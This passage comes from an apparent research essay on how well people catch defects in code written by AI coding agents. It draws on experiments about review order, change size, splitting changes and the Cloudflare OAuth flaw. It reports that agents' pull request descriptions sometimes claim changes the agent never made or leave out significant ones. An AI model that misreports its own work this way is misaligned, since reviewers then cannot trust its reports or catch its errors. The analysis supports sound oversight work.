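Reviewers also spread their comments more thinly over large changes. According to Rahman and colleagues, each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any one file receives a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, twenty additional files multiply the odds by 0.913²⁰, or about 0.16.

Suppose each file in a five-file pull request has a 30% chance of receiving a comment. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. In a 25-file pull request, the odds are 0.43 × 0.16, or about 0.07, a chance of about 6.5%. Among files that do receive comments, the expected number of comments per file also falls by 1.7% for each file added to the pull request, or about 29% for twenty.

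However, the expected number of files with a comment changes little. It is 1.5 in the five-file pull request (5 × 0.30) and 1.6 in the 25-file one (25 × 0.065), with a peak of about 2.2 in between. Limited time or patience could explain this pattern, but large changes may also include more files that need no comment, and a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to say. The lower comment rate per file is therefore only weak evidence of a fall in detection.

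If reviewers run out of time or patience, missed bugs should be most common in files at the end of the list, which review tools usually sort alphabetically. The latent bug rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, but the overall correlation between a file's position and whether its next change was a bug fix was very weak, at 0.022.

So many files have the label that it is hard to tell how much a rise of 4.8 points matters. If every label represents a defect that reviewers missed, the share of files with a missed defect rose by about 8%. If instead only 10 of the 56.7 points came from missed defects, and the rest came from maintenance that would have happened anyway at the same rate at every position, that share rose from 10% to 14.8%, or by almost half.

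The rise may also have little to do with position. Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth. Pull requests with more than 20 files had an overall rate above 59%, so their size could account for much of the difference. Researchers would have to compare early and late files in pull requests of the same size to isolate the effect of position.

Alphabetical order puts different kinds of files in different places, and shared components, for example, may tend to come early. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 57.6% of developers also said they used some other reading order. An experiment in which Fregnan and colleagues planted defects gives better evidence that reviewers miss more in later files.

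### How long careful reading takes

The strongest argument against very large changes may be the time they take to read. At 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes five hours. SmartBear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, so the reviewer would need at least four sittings.

| Lines in the change | At 250 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour | At 1,000 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
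| 200 | 48 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 400 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1 hour | 24 minutes |
| 800 | 3 hours 12 minutes | 2 hours | 48 minutes |
| 2,000 | 8 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |

The slowest speed in the table is the baseline in *Code review Metrics*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP. OWASP uses this speed to plan how long a review will take and warns against using it to judge quality. Cohen says that a reviewer who goes faster than the fastest speed in the table probably isn't looking at the code at all.

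The limit of about 400 lines an hour is less certain than the arithmetic. At Cisco, slower reviews found more defects per line, but finding defects also slows reviewers down, because they have to understand each problem and describe it to the author. A reviewer may get through 800 lines in an hour because the lines contain no defects. Researchers would have to assign the pace at random to test whether slower reading improves detection.

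Cohen's one-hour limit doesn't independently support his limits on size and speed, because he calculated it by dividing a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. He argued that the whole study was more credible because this result agreed with other studies, which suggest that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes. But many other pairs of limits would also give one hour, such as 800 lines at 800 lines an hour.

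Some lines also take longer to read than others. As *Modern Code Review* points out, 400 lines of a well-documented interface can require much less effort than 50 lines of a complex algorithm that runs tasks in parallel. The developers at Cisco were reading code written by people, and agent-written code may be faster or slower to read.

Many developers accept changes well above the recommended size. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, surveyed 75 people from industry and open-source projects, most of them experienced. The median respondent would accept up to 800 lines in one review, which takes two hours at 400 lines an hour. The survey asked what people would accept, so it doesn't show that they can review 800 lines well.

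AI tools can push an ordinary change towards that size. At one company described in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, the average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines, which would raise the reading time from 35 minutes to just over two hours. The median grew from 66 to 210 lines, which would raise the reading time from about 10 minutes to 32. A typical change was still close to the lower limit of the rule, and large changes accounted for most of the extra reading.

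Splitting a large change doesn't reduce the total reading time. Ten 200-line changes at half an hour each still take five hours. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) examined 826,259 merged pull requests and found that smaller ones weren't accepted or merged any faster. Much of the time before merging may be spent waiting, since even a change that takes five minutes to read can sit in a queue for a day.

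Splitting a change does shorten each review session, and it lets a reviewer reject one part without holding up the rest. But if the shop's agent had put the discount rule in one pull request and a new refund function in another, each might have looked correct on its own.

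## Reading a change piece by piece

A reviewer can read every file in a pull request and still miss a fault that lies between two of them. According to *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2017), review tools list files alphabetically, which leaves the reviewer to work out how the parts connect. In slides for a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of the reviews he and his colleagues studied, reviewers began with the first file shown. After that they followed the list less closely, with just under 40% of their moves going to the next file.

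Reading the files one at a time would be enough if reviewers gave each the same attention and no defect involved more than one file. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### The same bug in the first file and the last

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and did not tell participants about either. For a second group, they renamed the files, which swapped the bugs' positions.

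One bug was in a method that calculates a discount from a customer's membership level. According to the comment above the method, levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. The other bug was in a list of shipping rates by country. The UK entry lacked the "break" statement that ends an entry, so the program ran on into the next entry and doubled the shipping cost.

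When the file with the discount bug came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds. For a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a bug, a reduction that large would lower the chance to about 26%.

Position made no significant difference for the missing "break". In first place, 26 of 50 participants (52%) found it, and in last place, 24 of 56 (43%) did. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range of about 0.7 to 3.1 for the odds ratio. That range includes the discount bug's ratio of 2.75, so the true effect of position could be the same for both kinds of bug.

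Later papers have reported this result loosely. Rahman and colleagues, for example, twice say that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The 64% was the reduction in the odds of detection when a bug was in the last file instead of the first, and it applied only to the discount bug. That bug's likelihood of detection was 69% higher in the first file (61% versus 36%), so their figure happens to be close. For the missing "break", the increase was only 21% and could be due to chance.

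The participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have spent some of the extra time getting their bearings, but the difference is also consistent with attention declining during a review. So is the finding that later files received fewer comments in the open-source projects that Fregnan and colleagues also examined. Nearly three quarters of the participants said that position hadn't affected whether they found the discount bug, but they had little basis for judging this because each saw the files in only one order.

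Fregnan and colleagues made sure that the first and last files were unrelated, and a reviewer could find either bug by reading one file. So reviewers' attention was uneven even when the defects were arranged in the way that made them easiest to find.

### Defects spread over several parts

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) looked at delocalised defects, which span separate parts of the code. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had ever contributed to. The changes contained 22 functional defects, most of them planted, and 6 of the 22 were delocalised. Everyone reviewed the small change first and then the two large ones in random order.

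The small change let users rearrange the columns in jEdit's file browser. One part defined a function that takes a column's old position and then its new one. Another part called this function with the positions swapped. Each part looks fine alone, so to catch the defect the reviewer has to remember the order in one while reading the other.

The memory that people use for this is called working memory. Forty-five of the participants took a working memory test, in which they had to remember a series of letters while doing a sum after each one. Their scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalised defects they found, and −0.01 with the number of other defects. If no two reviewers had tied, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the better memory found more delocalised defects in 62% of pairs, which is a modest advantage. The time participants spent had a stronger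 correlation with the number of delocalised defects they found (0.44), although this may be partly because writing up a defect takes time.

The average numbers of defects found give these detection rates:

| Change | Files | Lines shown | Delocalised defects found | Other defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 76% of 1 | 50% of 2 |
| Large, moving to a new way of running background tasks | 7 | 490 | 35% of 2 | 35% of 7 |
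| Large, extending the search feature | 7 | 233 | 21% of 3 | 41% of 7 |

In the small change, reviewers found the delocalised defect more often than the others. In the two large changes together, they found 27% of the delocalised defects and 38% of the rest. A delocalised defect isn't necessarily hard to find, because in a 31-line change its two parts are close enough to compare at a glance.

The defects in the table differ from one change to the next, so some of the contrast may come from which defects the researchers chose. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues also planted two calls with swapped values in the 490-line change, like the one in the small change. Reviewers found the swap in the small change 76% of the time and those in the large change 32% to 40% of the time, depending on which swap it was and whether the change came second or third.

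The small change always came first, so tiredness could have lowered the later rates. But reviewers did about equally well on the swaps whether the 490-line change was their second review or their third, which suggests that tiredness didn't matter much. The experiment can't separate the number of lines from the complexity of the code, because the large changes had more of both. It also doesn't show whether reviewers had too much to keep in mind or tried less hard. If their memory was overloaded, reviewers with lower memory scores should have had a larger drop in performance, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this.

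Baum and colleagues also varied the order of the parts. Their 2017 theory predicts that reviewers work more efficiently when related parts are next to each other. Eighteen people reviewed one change in a good order and the other in a bad one, with each file kept in one piece. The median was 8.7 defects an hour in the good order and 5.5 in the bad one. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and in another comparison the averages slightly favored the worse order. One participant called a change in the worse order "pure code chaos", but the researchers drew no firm conclusion about efficiency.

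### Code that isn't in the diff

The participants in the jEdit experiment could see all the code they needed, even for the delocalised defects. In the discount-code example, the reviewer couldn't, because half of the refund fault was in a function that the agent hadn't changed. Detection rates for faults like this one are probably lower than the table's rates for delocalised defects, because the reviewer also has to open the right file.

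Reviewers sometimes mention code outside a change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on pull requests by coding agents in 2,034 GitHub repositories (each holding a project's code). A program searched for the file and function names in each comment in the project's code from before the change. In 6.5% of the comments, at least one name matched existing code that the agent hadn't changed. When the program searched for the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, it found matches for only 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments.

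One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in another folder, but the agent had apparently not found it or not considered using it. Reviewers also pointed to modules whose conventions the new code should follow. According to Farrag, a check by hand and by language models suggests that about 82% of the program's matches on agents' pull requests were right and that it found about 59% of such references. Correcting for the wrong matches and the missed references raises the share from 6.5% to about 9%.

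These references were more common in larger repositories, with an odds ratio of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. At that rate, a share of 6.5% would become 8.6% in a repository ten times as large. Comments on pull requests without signs of agent use showed a similar rise, so the problem may not be specific to agents. Farrag suggests that either larger repositories have more existing code for reviewers to mention, or their contributors have seen a smaller part of the code and need more pointers.

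A reviewer can only mention outside code that she knows about or goes looking for. If nobody on the team remembers a suitable existing function, the agent's duplicate passes without comment, and Farrag's program has nothing to count. The 9% therefore measures how often reviewers used knowledge from outside the diff, but how often they needed it is unknown. As a repository grows, that need may well grow faster than the number of comments, because reviewers of a very large repository have also seen only part of it.

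Missing code is hard to notice for a related reason. A line that should have changed and didn't is either absent from the diff or looks like harmless context. Careful reading helps only if something visible reveals the omission. Both of the bugs that Fregnan and colleagues planted were omissions, and about half of the participants found each one. They could find the discount bug by comparing the code with the comment above it, and the missing "break" by comparing the UK with the other countries in the list.

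The unchecked quantity in the vacation experiment had no such clue beside it, and only 21% of reviewers found it. The two experiments used different code and different people, so the gap between half and 21% may have other causes. The refund fault gives the reviewer even less information. Reading the diff more slowly won't show her which other parts of the shop depend on what a customer paid, which might include refunds, invoices, sales tax and loyalty points. She has to work that out herself, then check whether the agent dealt with each one.

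### Splitting a change that has two purposes

Splitting a large change into smaller ones seems sensible if reviewers struggle to hold it all in mind. Another reason to split a change is that it mixes unrelated work. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, by di Biase and colleagues (2019), reports an experiment on the second reason.

The 28 participants were 12 developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They first added three features to a small Java version of an arcade game to become familiar with it. Then they reviewed two changes. One gave an enemy character its artificial intelligence, and the other moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common place. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted functional defects. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received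 a separate pull request for each.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (out of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| False reports of defects | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 minutes 51 seconds | 12 minutes 39 seconds |

Splitting the change didn't help reviewers find more defects. The detection rate was 48% for the mixed pull request and 40% for the separate ones, and only one participant found the third defect. But each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. A rough 95% range for the effect of splitting, calculated from the averages and their spread, runs from 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better.

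Only the difference in the number of false reports was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes and chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, it is useful because the code's author has to investigate every false report. In one false report, a reviewer of the mixed pull request objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. The reviewer could have checked this in the rest of the project.

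The extra suggestions may mean that people who received separate pull requests had more attention left for code quality. But the difference wasn't significant, and a few reviewers who made many suggestions could have produced it.

Even the mixed change was small, at 100 lines. In the jEdit experiment, the swapped values became much harder to find at some change size between 31 and 490 lines, so splitting might help more with a change of several hundred lines. Splitting might also do harm if the pieces depend on each other more than these two did.

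### When splitting lowers the detection rate

Some simple arithmetic shows how a split can make each piece easier to review and still let more defects through. Suppose a share *s* of the defects in a change each lie within a single piece, and a reviewer finds each of these with probability *p*. The remaining defects, a share of 1 − *s*, span two or more pieces, and she finds each of them with probability *q*. The expected detection rate is

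detection rate = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

We can apply the formula to the two large jEdit changes by counting each separately displayed part as a piece. Of the 19 defects in these changes, 14 each lay within a single part. Reviewers found 38% of those 14 and 27% of the other 5. The formula gives 14/19 × 0.38 + 5/19 × 0.27, or about 35%, which is the overall rate that Baum and colleagues measured.

Splitting a change more finely should raise *p*, because each piece is easier to understand. But if the new boundaries run through related code, some defects that used to lie within one piece now span two, so *s* falls. *q* may fall as well, because the reviewer sees the related parts at different times, or two people review them. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any experiment:

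| How the change is split | *s* | *p* | *q* | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into a few large pieces | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| More finely, through related code | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| More finely, between unrelated work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

In the second row, the reviewer judges each piece better, but the detection rate falls from 48% to 40%. With *s* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, *p* would have to reach 0.86 to bring the rate back to 48%. In the third row, the boundaries fall between unrelated pieces of work, so no additional defects span them and the rate rises to 52%.

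The drop in *q* is the least certain part of the second row. Defects that span two pieces only because of the new boundary may be easier to find than defects that already spanned two pieces, since their parts used to be close together. If so, the average *q* could rise. With *p* at 0.7, it would have to reach 0.26 for the finer split to break even.

In the shop, the agent could put the discount rule in one pull request and the web page where customers enter their codes in another. This split would be harmless as long as the rule doesn't rely on the page to check anything. But if each pull request relies on the other to reject expired codes, neither rejects them, and each reviewer sees code that would be correct if the other pull request did.

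### Successive commits or the net diff

When an agent has built a pull request in several commits, a reviewer can either read the commits in order or read the net diff, which compares the code before the first commit with the code after the last. According to *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can sort a finished change into sensible commits, an agent may explore several fixes, touch many files, add tests, reorganise nearby code and update configuration in one session before it returns a final version.

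The net diff leaves out everything the agent tried and then undid. Suppose the shop's agent adds a check for expired discount codes in its second commit and removes it in its fourth because a test fails. The net diff doesn't contain the check. A reviewer who reads the commits sees the deletion, which is much easier to notice than missing code, and can ask why the agent removed the check.

Some of the steps that led to a change may also be missing from the commits. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes a developer who starts with an incomplete request, notices that the agent has misunderstood it, adds constraints and rejects a design before settling on a version that works. Unless the agent saved a commit at each stage, the reviewer has to infer the reasons for the final design from the code.

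Reading commit by commit has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer never sees the finished change in one place. Say the agent's first commit stores a discount as a percentage and adds a line that calculates the price correctly from it. The third commit switches to storing an amount in pounds but doesn't update that line. The line was right when the reviewer read it, and it doesn't appear again in the third commit. The net diff shows the line and the new storage format together. *D-Diff* (2026), which presents a tool for editing the boundary between two commits, notes that tools showing one diff at a time force developers to compare diffs from memory. The jEdit results suggest that reviewers do badly at this.

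Reading commit by commit can also take much longer. Suppose an agent adds, rewrites and removes code until its commits total 900 changed lines, while the net diff has only 400. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer needs two and a quarter hours to read the commits, compared with one hour for the diff, and spends some of that time on faults the agent has already fixed.

The splitting formula applies to commits too, with each commit as a piece. Commits help if each one does a single job, but D-Diff's developers point out that people often mix several intentions in one commit. An agent that commits whenever it reaches a stopping point may do the same, and may also spread one job over several commits. This would lower *s* without making the pieces much easier to understand.

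An agent can tidy its commits afterwards. In *AtomicCommitBench*, the agent receives only the original code and the finished change, and groups the edits into commits without writing new code. The resulting history may be easier to read, but it no longer records how the agent worked. The check for expired codes, for example, would be missing from every commit, just as it is from the net diff.

Participants in the experiments by Fregnan, Baum and di Biase and their colleagues all reviewed finished changes, so the results don't show whether reading the net diff or the individual commits catches more defects. The net diff is the safer choice for a reviewer who has time for only one, since it shows the code that will run. The commits are most useful when she suspects something is missing and wants to know whether the agent ever wrote it.

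## How reviewers read code written by AI

Reviewers may find more or fewer defects in a coding agent's changes than in a colleague's for two reasons. They may read differently because they know AI wrote the code, or the code may be harder to check regardless of who they think wrote it. Better instructions can change how reviewers read, but if the code is harder to check, the team has to change what agents submit.

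### The same code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the belief alone that AI wrote code changes how people review it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, which came from two open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In two of the files, the researchers labelled one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants but not others.

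Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to record fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. They used total fixation time to measure how long someone studied a passage, and saccade length to measure thoroughness, because people make shorter jumps when they read closely than when they skim.

Participants fixated longer on labelled passages. The statistical model's main estimate is about 39% more time (95% range 9% to 75%), but the effect varied a lot between passages. Participants spent about 5 more seconds (33%) on a tricky six-line passage, 15 more seconds (60%) on a 25-line one, and almost no extra time on the shortest. The eye jumps between fixations were about the same length with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

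That conclusion depends on what counts as thorough. Reading a passage line by line a second time doesn't change the length of a reader's jumps, but most people would call it extra scrutiny.

The extra time may also come mostly from how the passages were presented, rather than from distrust of AI. The researchers highlighted the labelled passages and added a comment with the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, but did neither for the unlabelled ones. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code. A better comparison would give the unlabelled passages the same highlight, a written request and a human author's name.

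Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who fixated longer on buggy code found more bugs, but someone who has spotted a bug tends to keep looking at it. The extra time could mean that reviewers find more defects in code they think AI wrote, or that they find the same number more slowly.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had ten students review six bug fixes for JFreeChart, an open-source charting library, and recorded whether they reached the right answer. The researchers randomly attributed three of the fixes to a programmer called David Gilbert and three to jGenProg, a program that repairs bugs automatically. The students spent almost the same time on both kinds, about 350 seconds per fix. But they looked more at the code when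 they thought a person had written the fix, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

Reviewers correctly judged 65% of the fixes labelled as machine-written and 60% of those labelled as human-written. With only 30 reviews per label, a rough 95% range for the machine label's effect on accuracy runs from 20 percentage points worse to 30 points better. The experiment is also too small to show whether looking at the tests helped.

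Khojah's participants had no tests to look at, which may be why they gave their extra attention to the code. Relying on tests is also riskier with a coding agent than it was in JFreeChart, where the fix had to pass the project's own tests, because agents often write the tests along with the code. If the shop's agent gets the discount rule wrong, its tests may contain the same error and pass.

The effect of the author's name extends beyond AI. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) found that people review code of the same quality differently depending on who appears to have written it.

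### What reviewers expect AI to get wrong

In interviews after the experiment, 20 of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants said they had treated the labelled code like any other. The other 12 had looked for different things depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and coding conventions, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and said they paid it little attention unless they had time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that they spent longer on the labelled passages.

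These expectations may affect detection more than a few extra seconds of review do. In the vacation experiment, some reviewers missed the SQL injection because they were looking for other things. A reviewer who expects an agent to write correct code with clumsy names may likewise look for bad names and miss functional defects.

Company policies often don't help, according to Khojah and colleagues, because they tell developers to check AI-written code carefully without specifying what to check.

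### Tidy code that does the wrong thing

AI-written code might be harder to check because it can look right when it is wrong. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The task is to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "dog" and "cat" should become "god" and "tac". An AI-written version reverses the words, sorts them, and then reverses them again, which returns "dog" and "cat". The code is short and each step has an accurate comment, so the error is apparent only when the reader compares the code with the task.

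Zi and colleagues asked 32 beginning programmers to predict what short functions written by Code Llama would return. They succeeded in only 32.5% of 160 tasks. One reason was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The experiment included no human-written functions for comparison, so it can't show that AI-written code is harder to understand. The participants were also beginners, and Code Llama is now far out of date.

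A reviewer may treat untidy code as a sign that the author was careless and look harder for bugs there. The best-known comparison of AI-written and human code suggests that AI-written code isn't especially tidy. This is some evidence against the plausible worry that an agent's code is equally tidy whether or not it is correct, which would make tidiness useless as a cue.

### CodeRabbit's 1.7 times as many issues

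CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 open-source pull requests. The 320 that CodeRabbit classified as co-authored by AI averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the other 150. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI co-authored group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

CodeRabbit used its own classification of "issues", which aren't necessarily defects. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, the pull requests went through automated review, and the human-written ones had 240 "critical" issues per 100 pull requests. The average human change to these projects probably didn't have more than two critical defects, so the tool probably raised many false alarms or exaggerated the severity of issues. The ratio of 1.7 could still be right if false alarms inflated both groups'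 counts by the same proportion, but the style of AI-written code may affect how often an automated reviewer flags it.

CodeRabbit inferred that AI had written the pull requests that showed signs of its involvement, and assumed that people had written the rest. It acknowledges that some of the "human" pull requests may have involved AI. If AI does increase the number of issues, mislabeling those pull requests would make the measured gap between the two groups too small. But developers who leave signs of AI in their pull requests may also edit its output less, which would make the gap too large.

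The counts are also per pull request, so if the AI-written pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, they had no more issues per line.

CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool and recommends it at the end of its announcement. The company benefits if readers conclude that AI-written code has more problems than people can handle.

Even if the 1.7 figure were exactly right, it would measure only how many problems there are, not how hard they are to find. Suppose a batch of human-written changes has 10 defects and a similar batch of agent-written changes has 17. If reviewers find half the defects in each, they miss 5 in the first batch and 8 or 9 in the second. To miss only 5 in the agent-written batch, they would have to find 12 of the 17, or 71%.

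The detection rate depends on the mix of defects, because reviewers are poor at noticing missing checks. CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling, such as missing checks for empty values, nearly twice as often in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. Since issues of all kinds were 1.7 times as common, these gaps made up only a slightly larger share of the total. CodeRabbit found no type of issue unique to AI-written code. Both findings give some support to applying detection rates from human-written code to agents' changes, at least for the same type of defect.

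### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Reviewers rely on a pull request's description to know what the diff is supposed to do. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents from 0 to 1 for mismatches between description and code. Whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentioned made up 40% of the score. Whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code and whether its wording suited the type of task made up 30% each.

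The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, which flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. When they checked 600 pull requests by hand, they found that this cutoff flagged 55% of the serious mismatches, and that 74% of the pull requests it flagged were serious mismatches. Correcting for the missed mismatches and false alarms gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. The true number could be higher, because the researchers spread their sample across the range of scores, which probably overrepresents the obvious mismatches.

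A false description can also get a good score. Suppose the shop's agent writes that refunds now take discounts into account, but it has only renamed a variable in the refund function. The description still mentions the right kind of file and has a suitable length. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their diffs, but that measure can also miss a false description, because sentences like "refunds pay back the discounted price" and "refunds pay back the list price" are about the same subject and share most of their words.

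Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or seriously mismatched descriptions by hand and found that 45% claimed changes the agent hadn't made, while 22% left out significant changes it had made. A claim about a change that wasn't made could help a reviewer who checks it, just as the comment above the discount method could help participants in the file-order experiment find the bug. But a reviewer who trusts the claim has less reason to ask whether the check for expired codes is there.

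Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, so it may not show that reviewers are good at spotting false descriptions. The last row of this table is calculated from Gong and colleagues' figures.

| Agent | Merged, serious mismatch | Merged, other pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |
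| GitHub Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four | 62.2% of 172 | 82.5% of 20,400 |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may therefore have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged regardless of the description. The mismatched pull requests also received fewer comments on average (0.37 versus 0.64), which is more consistent with abandonment than with careful review.

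A regression that controlled for the agent and the size of the change still linked mismatches between description and code to lower acceptance, so reviewers may well notice some of them. But projects merged 115 of the 406 changes with mismatches. Their reviewers may have missed the mismatch, or noticed it and accepted good code with a bad description.

### An author who can't be questioned as a colleague can

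A reviewer can ask a colleague why they wrote something strange, and may also give them the benefit of the doubt. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that if a person had written oddly complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", but that the same code from AI would just seem strange. This suspicion could help if it leads reviewers to check odd code they would have excused in a colleague's work.

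A reviewer can also ask the agent about the code, and it will usually answer. But if the agent has no record of its earlier session, it has to work out the reasons from the code, much as the reviewer does. The developer who gave the agent its task knows what she wanted, but she may never have thought about the line the reviewer is asking about. Khojah's participants disagreed about whether the developer or the reviewer is responsible for verifying the code, which makes it easy for each to rely on the other.

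The prompt can answer some of the questions a reviewer would have asked. Of the 14 participants who used it, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two as both. In one labelled function, the prompt and the code were about converting Celsius to Kelvin but the comment mentioned Fahrenheit, so someone comparing the three could see that the comment was wrong. The prompt is less useful if the mistake is in the request. If the shop's developer never mentioned refunds, the agent's code can match the prompt and still refund customers too much.

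*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The code may be harder to understand, or reviewers may be more suspicious of it. They may also ask for more revisions because an agent makes them quickly and asking doesn't risk annoying a colleague. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations using records of ordinary reviews, because reviewers often know that AI wrote the code.

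### A missing check in Cloudflare's login library

In early 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. Its engineers wrote most of the library by prompting Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the documentation, security experts familiar with the relevant standards reviewed every line and checked the code against them. The reviewers knew that AI had written the code, and at least one of them, the engineer who started the project, was an AI sceptic who had expected to laugh at the results.

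The reviewers still missed a basic check. After a user approves an app, the OAuth server sends the user's browser to a web address specified in the request, along with a code that the app can exchange for access. The server has to check that the app has registered that address, or an attacker could have the code sent elsewhere. The library checked the address when the app exchanged the code, but not before sending the code, when the check is much more important. Under certain conditions, an attacker who lured a user to a malicious website could have taken over that user's access.

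OSV's security advisory, *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), describes the missing check as a well-known mistake. According to the advisory, the library's author had thought about the requirement a lot while designing the library but forgot to make sure the check was in the code. MITRE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists Cloudflare as the organisation that reported it but does not explain how the flaw was discovered. GCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes another flaw in the same library that let an attacker skip a further safeguard.

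Reviewers can read every line of a change and still not notice that a check is missing. The omission may have been harder to notice because the check was present at the later step, and a reviewer who remembered seeing it could assume that the library had dealt with the requirement. The Chromium OS data showed that reviewers of human-written code often miss this kind of defect too.

The case shows that expert, suspicious reviewers can miss a defect even when they read every line, but not that AI made the defect more likely or harder to find. The advisory doesn't specify whether Claude left the check out or the author removed it, and engineers writing the library by hand could have forgotten it too. The documentation mentions many improvements to Claude's first output, so the reviewers did catch other problems, but nobody has published a count that would give a detection rate.

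### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that measured how many defects people find in real agent-written changes of realistic size. None of the experiments above had experienced developers look for defects in a coding agent's changes.

A good experiment would give the same tasks to developers and to a coding agent, then tell some reviewers of each change that a person wrote it and others that AI did. Researchers could then compare reviews of the same change under different labels to measure the effect of believing that AI wrote it, and compare reviews of human and agent changes under the same label to see whether agents' code is harder to check.

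A study comparing how often reviewers find defects in human-written and agent-written changes would need far more people than these studies had. If reviewers find a given defect 50% of the time in human-written changes and 40% of the time in agent-written ones, researchers would need nearly 400 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a reliable list of the defects in each change, but planting defects and using later fixes to identify them both have the drawbacks described in the first section.

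## How much agent-written code people review

Reviewers can't find a defect in a change they never read. The detection rates in the earlier sections all come from changes that somebody reviewed, so the share of all defects that human review catches is lower:

overall detection rate = share of changes reviewed × detection rate when reviewed.

Suppose the shop's agents open 100 pull requests a month, each with one defect. People review 80 of them and find half of the defects in those, so they find 40 defects and 60 escape. Then the agents start opening 200 a month, while people still have time to review only 80. Reviewers still find half of the defects in the pull requests they review, but the share of all defects they find falls from 40% to 20%, and 160 escape instead of 60.

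The formula assumes that defects are spread evenly over the changes. If the team instead reviews the riskiest 80 changes, which contain 150 of the 200 defects, and people catch half of those, they find 75 defects, or 37.5% of the total. The overall rate depends on the share of defects in reviewed changes. Nobody can observe that share directly, so researchers count reviewed changes instead.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

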